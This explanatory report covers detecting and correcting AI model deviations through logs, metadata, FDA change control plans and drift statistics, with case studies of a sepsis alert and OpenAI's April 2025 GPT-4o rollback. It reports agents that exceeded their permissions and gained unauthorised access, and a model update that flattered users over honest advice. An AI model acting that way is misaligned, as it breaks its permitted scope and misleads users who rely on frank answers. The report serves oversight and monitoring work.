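# Using logs, metadata and technical documentation to detect and correct AI model deviations

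## What is recorded about an AI model, and what counts as a deviation

An organisation that uses an AI model normally expects it to stay within certain limits, but the model can leave those limits after release. The people responsible for it then depend on records to notice the deviation, look for its cause and correct it. The records are automatic logs of what the model did, data about the version and settings in use, and written documentation of how its developers built and tested it.

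Suppose a regulator approves a model that reads chest scans, on condition that it detects at least 90% of patients who have a certain lung disease. At a quarterly review, a hospital group finds that the model detected 840 of the 1,000 patients whom specialists diagnosed with the disease, or 84%. Staff have to find out when the detection rate began to fall, which patients are affected and why. They cannot tell any of this from the average. The model may be slightly worse everywhere or very bad at one clinic, and those two situations call for different repairs.

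### The approved range

A model's approved range is the set of limits on performance, behaviour, use or procedure within which someone approved it. A deviation is any departure from that range by the model, or by the process that trains it or delivers its answers to users.

Regulators set some of these limits. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They had discussed targets with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of above 85% for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the system detects) and above 82.5% for specificity (the share of patients without it whom the system clears). The trial, at ten primary care sites, found a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The FDA authorised the system for adults aged 22 or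 older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease. A clinic that used IDx-DR on a teenager would therefore be using it outside its approved range, even if the result were correct.

The right baseline also depends on the conditions of measurement. An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. In the clinics, staff with four hours' training took the photographs, and the reference images covered more than twice as much of the retina. Anyone who used the laboratory figure as the baseline would see a ten-point fall in sensitivity even though the system was working properly.

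A contract can also fix the range. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a non-binding working document for public buyers, put the required accuracy levels and metrics in an annex. They oblige the supplier to keep logs, hand over technical documentation and take corrective action as soon as it has reason to think the system no longer conforms. Developers also write their own limits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". A written standard of behaviour is harder to check than a sensitivity figure, because someone has to judge whether an answer meets it.

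Many systems have no range precise enough to test against. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports what participants said at three workshops on monitoring held by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Some asked whether anyone had established performance baselines. They also wanted "deviation thresholds", agreed values at which a review or a correction must begin.

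### Five kinds of deviation

Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers, that can lower performance even though the model itself stays the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) calls a change in the mix of inputs, P(X), feature drift, and a change in the probability of an outcome given the input, P(Y | X), concept drift. The hospital group would have feature drift if it started to scan older patients, and concept drift if a new form of the disease left different marks on a scan.

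In a faulty model update, the developer replaces a model with a new version that is worse in some respect that testing missed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after which its answers became excessively flattering.

Faults in the software or instructions around a model can also cause deviations, even when the model itself is unchanged. Other programs prepare a model's inputs and pass on its outputs, and an error in any of them can spoil the result. *What is model drift?* (Holdsworth, Belcic and Stryker, 2024) gives the example of a data source that switches from kilometres to miles without the model's developers allowing for it. Language models also receive a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. In May 2025, a change to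 the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

An AI agent carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Its approved range consists largely of permissions, so it can complete its task and still deviate by exceeding them. Ezell and colleagues cite an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents went past their intended boundaries and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A single input and output will rarely explain such a case, so investigators need the transcript, the full log of one run, with its prompts, outputs, tool calls and any recorded reasoning.

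The last kind of deviation is a breach of the approved training procedure. Suppose a developer commits to keeping its test cases out of the training data, but some get in. The finished model may appear to perform very well because it was trained on some of the test cases, and logs of its daily use may not reveal a problem for months. The evidence is in the training records. The European Commission's clauses address such breaches by requiring the supplier to verify, before delivery, that the design and development process matches the technical documentation.

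Different kinds of deviation can produce the same symptom, and mistaking one for another causes problems. Leest and colleagues showed this with a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. Customers who listen less are more likely to cancel, but recorded listening can also fall because a program fails to match users to their activity and fills the gaps with zeros. The team simulated both situations and tried to estimate the model's F1-score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of cancelling customers the model identifies with the share of its cancellation predictions that are correct.

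They used two existing estimation methods. Importance weighting assumes that the customers have changed, and gives more weight to older, labelled cases that resemble the new data. Optimal transport assumes that only the recording has changed, so it pairs new cases with old ones and carries over the old outcomes. When customers' behaviour had changed, the average error in the estimated score was 0.01 for importance weighting and 0.41 for optimal transport. When the matching had failed for half of the records, the errors were 0.16 and 0.05. Assuming that performance had not changed gave errors of 0.12 in the first situation and 0.09 in the second, which was more accurate in each than using the method that assumed the wrong cause.

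### Logs, metadata and documentation

An event log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what a system received, did and returned. Metadata are data that describe a logged event or a model, such as the model version, server, settings, user group or data source. Staff can use them to sort events by where they occurred and under which version. Technical documentation describes a system's purpose, design, data, tests, limits and changes. It sets out how the system should behave, and without that standard staff could not identify a result as a deviation.

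One entry in the invented hospital's log might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 March, 10:42:17 | Places the event before or after a known change |
| Model version | Requested: "current"; answered: 4.2.1 | Exposes an update or a wrong version |
| Configuration | Decision threshold 0.50; image converter 7.3 | Exposes changed settings or surrounding software |
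| Input reference | Scan 88213, North Clinic | Leads to the stored scan and the patient group |
| Output | Score 0.41; "no disease found" | Shows what the clinic received |
| Server | Machine 17 | Exposes a fault confined to some machines |
| Outcome | Completed without error; specialist's diagnosis on 24 March: disease present | Shows whether the answer was right |

This is a missed case. The score was below the threshold, so the clinic received an all-clear, and the specialist's diagnosis contradicted it fifteen days later. The entry showed no problem on 9 March because the software had run without an error. Somebody has to link the later diagnosis to the scan reference before the entry can count as evidence. In other fields the wait is longer. A lender, for example, may learn only months afterwards that a borrower has defaulted.

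OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises the records software produces about its own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* provide a common list of fields for language models. The list separates the model a program requested from the model that answered, because a request for "gpt-4" might go to "gpt-4-0613". Other fields cover the server address, the type of any error, the reason the model stopped generating text, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. The published version was marked as in development, and OpenTelemetry has since moved the list to its own repository. A European standards catalogue lists ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, an international standard on the same subject, as a final draft.

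By default, software that follows the OpenTelemetry list does not record system prompts, user messages or the model's answers, because they are bulky and often private. For live systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes, the project recommends storing this content separately, under its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the log. An operator who relies on the default alone will know that a call took place and which model answered, but will have no copy of the instructions that led to a strange reply.

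Ezell and colleagues identified which records can help trace each kind of cause. Change logs and system documentation can reveal faults that the developer introduced, while user prompts and retrieved web pages can reveal causes specific to the situation. Timestamps, identifiers and the model's written reasoning help with every kind of cause, although the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer. They recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it when an investigation needs more time. They noted that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. A hospital that reviewed performance every quarter and kept its logs for 30 days would have lost the first two months of evidence before anyone looked. Some laws, including the EU's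 AI Act, set minimum retention periods.

### From alert to verified repair

An investigation starts with an alert, which may be a metric below its threshold, a complaint or a chance discovery. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that guidance on reporting and responding to incidents is lacking. One said it was unclear what the plan is once a monitor detects an anomaly.

The next step is to confirm the deviation, because a low figure may be due to chance in a small sample. If the hospital's 84% had come from 42 of 50 patients, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 71% to 92%, and the model might still be meeting its target. With 840 of 1,000 patients, the interval is about 82% to 86%, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. Even the IDx-DR trial, with 198 diseased patients in its analysis, had an interval from 81.8% to 91.2%. Deviations are harder to confirm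 in language models because the same prompt can produce different answers, so one bad reply is little evidence of how often bad replies occur.

Localisation means dividing the cases by their metadata until the affected group is separated from the rest. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 patients visited North Clinic after 2 February, and that the model caught 203 of them (68%) but 637 of the other 700 (91%). This comparison shows when the problem occurs and which patients it affects. A sudden drop on one date suggests a technical change, while a slow decline is more typical of drift. Localisation is harder when logs are spread across many machines, a barrier that workshop participants raised with Rao and colleagues, or when the machines' clocks disagree, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out.

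To find the cause, staff compare the entries with the documentation. The model version matches the approved one, but the image converter does not. The documentation lists version 7.2, and North Clinic installed 7.3 on 2 February. The timing alone does not prove that the converter caused the deviation, so staff run the 300 original scans through the old converter, with the same model and threshold. The model now finds 272 patients, or 91%, which shows that the converter was at fault. The clinic could not have run this test if it had saved only the converted images. Similar reruns of language models and agents need the same model version, settings and surrounding software as in the original incident.

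After the repair, staff repeat the measurement that raised the alert, this time using new patients and checking each clinic separately. They also check that the repair has not harmed results elsewhere. Like confirmation, verification takes time because the first 50 patients after the repair are too few to show whether detection is back above 90%.

The choice of remedy depends on the cause and on what the organisation has kept:

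| Remedy | What it does | Saved material it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Puts an earlier version of a model, setting or piece of code back into service | The earlier version in working order, and a record of the software and settings that ran with it |
| Changed instructions | Corrects the system prompt and leaves the model alone | Dated copies of earlier prompts, and test questions with known good answers |
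| Repaired code | Removes a fault in the software around the model or in its training | The code's history, and original inputs for a rerun |
| Retraining | Trains the model further or afresh on corrected or newer data | Training data and their sources, training code and settings, checkpoints (saved states of the model during training), and separate test cases |
| Withdrawal | Takes the model out of service | A fallback, such as an older system or a manual procedure, and a list of the users and decisions affected |

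Rollback is usually the quickest remedy, and it suits a faulty update. It does little against drift, because the earlier model would be used in the same changed conditions. The usual remedy for drift is retraining, provided that the inputs are sound. If North Clinic had attributed the problem to a change in its patients and retrained the model on the badly converted scans, it would have fitted the model to a software fault, and performance could have fallen again once someone repaired the converter. After a breach of the training procedure, developers may be able to return to a checkpoint from before the breach, if they saved one. Restoring an earlier version of an agent does not bring back a file it deleted or close an account it opened, so staff need the log of its actions to find and reverse each one.

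## Medical AI: a performance range and retraining plan approved in advance

A company that sells a medical device in the United States generally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining an AI model can be such a change, so a company whose model is losing accuracy might have to wait for the FDA before fixing it. To avoid this wait, the company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. The company can then make the changes in the plan without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed methods.

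These plans appeared as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave them a statutory basis in December 2022. The guidance now in force is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. It replaced the 2024 guidance of the same title, which had the same three parts and explained them at length. The guidance is advice, but a maker that departs from its own authorised plan can end up selling an unlawful product. The EU's AI Act also has a rule for changes that a provider planned in advance.

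### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each change the maker intends to make and the performance it expects afterwards. In the 2024 text, the FDA recommended a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. For the invented chest-scan model, one change might be retraining on new scans from the same types of machine to raise sensitivity above 90% without lowering specificity. Another might be extending the model to scans from two new scanner models.

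The maker also states how often it expects to update the model and whether people or software will install the updates. It has to say whether every hospital will receive the same version. The FDA is willing to consider plans that let a model adapt to one hospital, if the maker explains which local conditions justify it. Two hospitals with the same product could then run different models, so an investigator would need the version number in each log entry to tell them apart.

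The second part is the modification protocol, which sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. The third, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change and how the maker will limit the risks. It must also assess the combined effects of the changes. For example, retraining might make the chest-scan model more sensitive to faint marks, and a new scanner might produce more faint marks with no medical significance. Each change could pass its own test, but together they could still give a clinic far too many false alarms.

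### What the protocol has to settle

In the protocol, the maker first specifies which patients and sites new data will come from, how it will check their quality, and how it will establish the reference standard, meaning the best available account of each patient's true condition. For a chest scan, that might be the agreed opinion of three specialists. The maker then divides the data into training data for building the model, tuning data to help choose between candidate versions, and test data for measuring the performance of the chosen version.

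The developers must not have access to the test data while they work on the model. The FDA also recommended that test data generally come from different sites than the training data, because a model can learn the peculiarities of one hospital's machines. If a team tries ten retrained models on the same 1,000 scans and keeps the best, that model's score partly reflects luck. The FDA therefore asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this.

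The protocol identifies which parts of the software retraining may change and what will trigger it, such as a date, a certain quantity of new data or an observed drift.

The retrained model may replace the old one only if it passes the acceptance test. The maker chooses the measures, the statistical method and the pass mark before it sees any results. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the maker of a patient monitor wants to reduce false alarms. The retrained model must produce significantly fewer of them, and it must also pass a non-inferiority test, which checks that its sensitivity stays within an agreed margin of the original device's.

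Suppose the chest-scan model's baseline sensitivity is 90% and the agreed margin is three percentage points. The maker then has to show that a retrained version's sensitivity is above 87%. If the retrained version detects 895 of 1,000 diseased patients in the test set, the lower end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 87.9%, so the model passes. With the same detection rate in only 200 diseased patients, the lower end would be about 85.9% and the model would fail. A maker that wants a narrow margin therefore needs a test set with many diseased patients.

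The maker has to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If it compared each version only with the one before, and each update lost two percentage points, a model could fall from 90% to 80% over five updates without failing a test. The FDA also asks which high-risk subgroups the maker needs to evaluate.

When a retrained model fails a test and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker must record the failure and not release the model. The maker may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable, since a corrupted file can spoil a test, but a maker could use it to keep testing until a model passes. An inspector could discover this only from a complete record of the failed tests.

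The protocol describes how the maker will release the update to hospitals, what it will tell users about changes in performance, and how it will revise the device's labelling. The FDA asks makers whether they have criteria for rolling back an update, and whether they will rerun earlier patients' data on the new model and tell patients about clinically meaningful differences.

The 2024 text was less firm on monitoring. The FDA wrote that it "anticipates" makers will monitor safety and effectiveness as they change a device. In its list of questions, the FDA asks whether the maker has a risk-based plan to monitor performance in real use and, if not, why it does not need one. A maker could therefore have strict rules for retraining but only a loose plan for detecting when retraining is needed.

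Before 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality rules required device makers to document and approve each change, and to keep records for the device's expected life, but no less than two years after its release. Since then, the rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard whose requirements the agency considers substantially similar.

### Updates outside the plan

The FDA illustrated the boundary with invented devices, four of which appear here:

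| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within the margin | A claim that the model predicts instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software for primary care | Use on two more smartphones with suitable cameras | Use with a thermographic camera, or a version for patients |
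| Ventilator-settings software | Retraining for patients with a particular disorder | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Feeding-tube software for chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of a collapsed lung |

In the ventilator example, the plan included the change itself, but the maker could not use the reference standard it had promised and substituted another. The new model may well be better than the old one, but the FDA has not agreed to let the maker show this using the substitute standard, so the maker has to apply again.

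If a maker releases a significant change outside its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. Deciding not to make a planned change is not a breach. To change the plan itself, the maker usually has to submit a new application that summarises the updates it has already made.

Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If that older device has a plan, the maker must generally compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes were made under that plan. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

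### Detecting drift

A plan that uses drift as a trigger for retraining needs a way to measure it. The maker chooses a reference period in which the model stayed within its performance limits, then selects variables to track that don't require a diagnosis, such as patient age, scanner type, image brightness and the model's own scores. Staff divide each variable into groups and record the share of cases in each group during the reference period. Every month they calculate the shares again and compare them with the reference.

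A common way to make the comparison is the population stability index, or PSI:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the expected share of cases in band i, taken from the reference period, and aᵢ is the actual share this month. Suppose the chest-scan model's patients have become older:

| Age | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(a/e) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
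| 60 to 74 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 and over | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The PSI is about 0.06. Bands that grow and bands that shrink both add to the total, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. By a convention from credit scoring, a value below 0.1 requires no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 is worth checking, and a higher value indicates a large shift. This month's value would not raise an alert.

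These thresholds are the same regardless of the number of cases. When nothing has changed and the reference sample is large, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of cases. With three bands and 2,000 scans, that is 0.001, so the shift in age is real, if small. With ten bands and 50 scans, it is 0.18, and a clinic would get a false alert in most months. PSI also can't be calculated if a band is empty, so staff have to merge bands or add a small number to each.

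Suppose specialists' diagnoses for the same month show that 200 of the 2,000 patients had the disease, and that the model detected 168 of them, or 84%. If the true detection rate were still 90%, the standard error for 200 cases would be √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. The observed rate is 2.8 standard errors below 90%, a shortfall that would occur by chance in fewer than one month in a hundred. The model has left its approved range, although the PSI for age was below the alert level that month.

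Staff can check how much of the fall comes from the older patients. Suppose the model originally detected 92% of cases in the youngest group, 90% in the middle group and 85% in the oldest. If diseased patients have the same spread of ages as all patients, those rates give 90% overall with the old mix of ages and 89.3% with the new one. The change in age then explains less than one point of a six-point fall, and staff have to look for other causes. A faulty image converter, for example, would not affect patients' ages but might raise a PSI for image brightness. If the disease itself had begun to look different on a scan, every input measure might stay the same.

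Inputs can also change without a matching fall in measured performance. Kore and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested three drift detection methods on chest X-rays, using both the arrival of COVID-19 and artificial shifts. For this reason, they concluded that performance alone is a poor proxy for drift. Detection also depended heavily on the number of images and on which patient features had changed. A drift alert is therefore a better reason to investigate than to retrain automatically.

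### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

The best-known case from clinical use is an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan's hospital generated the alerts with a prediction model from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital deactivated the model in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the patient population and the model was producing spurious alerts. Fever had become common among patients with COVID-19, which made it a less reliable sign of bacterial sepsis.

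*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the daily number of alerts rose by 43% around the first COVID-19 cases, while the number of inpatients fell by 35%. Alerts per patient therefore rose by a factor of about 2.2, an increase that a count of alerts alone would have understated. Both figures can be calculated without knowing which patients had sepsis, so this kind of log can give a warning within days.

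It could not have exposed an older problem with the same model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. At the alert threshold examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and it ranked patients by risk much less accurately than Epic had reported. It had been performing badly all along, even though the alert rate was steady. Staff who used those months as their reference period would have measured drift from a baseline that was already unacceptable.

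Switching the alert off was a sensible response to a sudden change that nobody yet understood. Retraining in April 2020 would have meant using a few weeks of data on a disease that doctors were still learning to treat. Retraining becomes more plausible as data accumulate. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (Subasri et al., 2025) tested it on a model that predicted deaths in hospital, using the records of 143,049 inpatients at seven Toronto hospitals. Updating the model whenever a drift monitor raised an alert improved its performance during the pandemic. The study used past records, so no doctor was acting on the predictions.

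### Late and missing diagnoses

Measuring the chest-scan model's performance requires labels, here confirmed diagnoses, which arrive at different speeds. When the model flags a patient, a specialist may confirm the disease within days. A patient it wrongly clears may return only when the symptoms get worse. Suppose 120 of the month's 200 diagnoses arrive within four weeks, and the model had detected 114 of those patients, or 95%. The other 80 arrive over the next half-year, and it had detected only 54 of them. A report written after four weeks would show a detection rate well above the target, but the final rate is 84%.

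Staff can allow for this by fixing a waiting period and comparing only months that have completed it, although any alarm then comes later. In cancer screening, the wait can last years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. To find the cancers that screening had missed, the researchers had to count those diagnosed in the two years afterwards.

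There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. This is strong evidence that the AI system worked as the trial used it. But the women were screened in 2021 and 2022, and the results appeared in January 2026. A clinic could not wait that long to find out whether last month's software update had done harm.

Some predictions never receive a label. If specialists examine only the patients whom the model flags, they will find no missed cases, and the model's sensitivity will appear to be 100%. One remedy is to also examine a random sample of the patients it cleared. Suppose the chest-scan model clears 1,652 of the 2,000 patients. Specialists check a random quarter of those cleared (413 people) and find eight with the disease. That suggests 32 missed cases in all and a sensitivity of 84%, but because the estimate rests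 on only eight cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 74% to 91%. The hospital would have paid for 413 extra examinations and still could not be sure that the model's sensitivity had fallen below 90%.

The labels can also be biased towards the model's output. The FDA asks makers whether errors in their reference standard are independent of the model's errors. If specialists see the model's "no disease found" before they read a scan, they may overlook a faint mark that the model missed. The case then enters the monitoring and retraining data as a correct all-clear.

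### Retraining on outcomes that the model influenced

A useful model changes what happens to patients, and so changes the data used to retrain it. For example, 80 patients might have symptoms that would lead to sepsis in all of them without early treatment. The model flags all 80, staff treat them early, and 40 never develop sepsis. The records now show sepsis in only half of the patients with these symptoms. A model retrained on these records will give similar patients a lower score, perhaps below the alert threshold, and they may not be treated early. The same effect distorts monitoring, because the 40 patients whom the alert helped look like false alarms.

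*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (Vaid et al., 2023) estimated how large this effect could be by simulating the use of prediction models on about 130,000 critical care admissions in two US health systems. Retraining a mortality model once, after simulated doctors had begun to act on it, lowered its specificity by 9% to 39% at a fixed sensitivity of 90%. The size of the loss depended on assumptions about how often doctors followed the model and how well the treatment worked, both of which a real hospital would have to measure.

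To distinguish a false alarm from a prevented death, the log must record more than the score and the final diagnosis. It must also show whether the alert appeared on screen, whether anyone opened it and what treatment followed. A developer can then analyze cases in which the alert changed the patient's care separately, or estimate what would have happened without the alert. The developer can also run a retrained model silently for a period, recording its scores without showing them to staff. This keeps the new model from influencing its own test, although the old model may still affect the same patients.

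An acceptance test can miss this problem if its data come from the same months as the retraining data. The test data then contain the same altered outcomes, and the retrained model can pass because it has learned to predict them. Test data from before the model came into use avoid this, but they may no longer represent current patients.

### Monitoring after approval

Makers do find faults after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had been recalled, 182 times in total, and about 43% of those recalls came within a year of authorisation. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. A recall requires somebody to notice a fault and act on it, so these figures provide little information about devices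 whose performance has declined unnoticed.

The FDA asked about that gap in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which proposed no rules and was open until 1 December of that year. The agency observed that many AI devices are evaluated mainly through retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked hospitals and makers which measures they use in practice, whether they draw on sources such as health records and device logs, and how they handle incomplete data. It also asked what triggers a closer evaluation and how they define and respond to a decline in performance.

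In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. According to Covington, the agency asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for robust monitoring afterwards. This would make logs and labels much more important. Patients who use a device early would bear the risk if the monitoring were weak, and the sepsis and mammography studies show that it can take a long time to get a reliable answer.

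The paper also pointed out that many generative devices depend on a general-purpose model from another company, which may update it without consulting the device's maker. The maker could then have an authorised change control plan for its own changes but no control over the largest change. The FDA asked what contracts and technical controls would let makers detect and respond to such updates. Logging the exact version of the model that answered each request would be a start. According to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the paper received more than 500 comments.

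The FDA has yet to finalise its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, which has been in draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency listed finalising this guidance among its priorities for the next twelve months, along with drafting guidance on generative AI.

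## ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025: restoring the previous version

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered or agreed with users at the expense of honest advice, and OpenAI restored the previous version within a week. OpenAI had no acceptance test for sycophancy when it made the update, whereas a predetermined change control plan requires a device maker to settle the acceptance test before retraining a model.

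### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday 25 April, according to its 2 May postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff then monitored early usage and user feedback for two days. Complaints began immediately. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended.

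Late that night, staff changed the system prompt. The developer Simon Willison (2025) published the old and new wording, which another user had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe". The new one instructed the model to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee at first blamed the original prompt, but the company later confirmed that the "vibe" instruction was not the cause. Other observers had noticed that the instruction was much older than the update. With dated copies of the prompt, investigators could have seen from the start that it was an unlikely cause, because an unchanged instruction cannot by itself explain a sudden change in behaviour.

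The new prompt was a temporary fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) cites Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, who argued that training embeds sycophancy in a model's weights (the numbers that determine its answers) and that prompting alone cannot easily remove it.

OpenAI began the full rollback on Monday 28 April, and it took about 24 hours. Free users had the earlier version by Tuesday, and paying users were due to get it later that day. During the changeover, two people asking ChatGPT the same question could get answers from different versions of GPT-4o.

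### What the checks before release showed

Engineers had made many candidate versions of GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently. They tried the best few in an A/B test, which gives different groups of users different versions and compares the results. Staff came to call the winning version HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

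| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users preferred it |
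| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model felt helpful and in keeping with the Model Spec | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |

Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if nobody entered the Slack discussion in the formal review.

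OpenAI relied on favourable figures and released the update despite some testers' unease. In a later post, Willison called this the biggest miss of the affair. The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, since a company that held back every update a tester disliked would release very few. But OpenAI could have delayed this one long enough to find out what was bothering the testers and measure how often it happened.

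### Why the written rule raised no alarm

OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so HH's behaviour was outside the approved range. But a deviation from a written rule can be detected only if somebody compares the model's behaviour with the rule. OpenAI had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance, but no evaluation in its release process tracked sycophancy. Such a test was feasible, because Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

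Suppose a team writes 500 prompts in which the user presents a bad plan or a false belief. The old and new models answer all of them, and graders count the answers that endorse the user's mistake. If the old model endorses 50 and the new one 110, the rate has risen from 10% to 22%, a difference of about five standard errors. If the team agreed on a limit of 12% in advance, the new model fails, however popular it is. The team could also test whether the chatbot abandons a correct answer when the user objects, a fault described in Fortune (2025).

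The A/B test was no substitute, because users may like being flattered. It was also not independent of the training. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, and its A/B tests included the same kind of rating among their measures. HH's good result therefore partly showed that it had learned to please users, the behaviour in question. Medical monitoring similarly loses independence when specialists see a model's answer before making their own diagnosis.

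Logs of real conversations might have given an earlier warning. In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a stream of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way nobody else had. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

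Two months later, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags less than a week after release. The company could therefore compare a count with earlier values, whereas in April it had relied largely on complaints.

### How the reward may have changed

After a language model's initial training, OpenAI trains it further on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model answers prompts, and the training software scores the answers with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The software then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns.

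The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. The main signal scores a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while user ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66, so training favours frankness. At 40%, the scores are 0.68 and 0.72, and training favours flattery. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight towards agreeable answers could therefore pass separate tests but together make training favour flattery. For the same reason, the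 FDA asks device makers to assess the combined effects of their changes.

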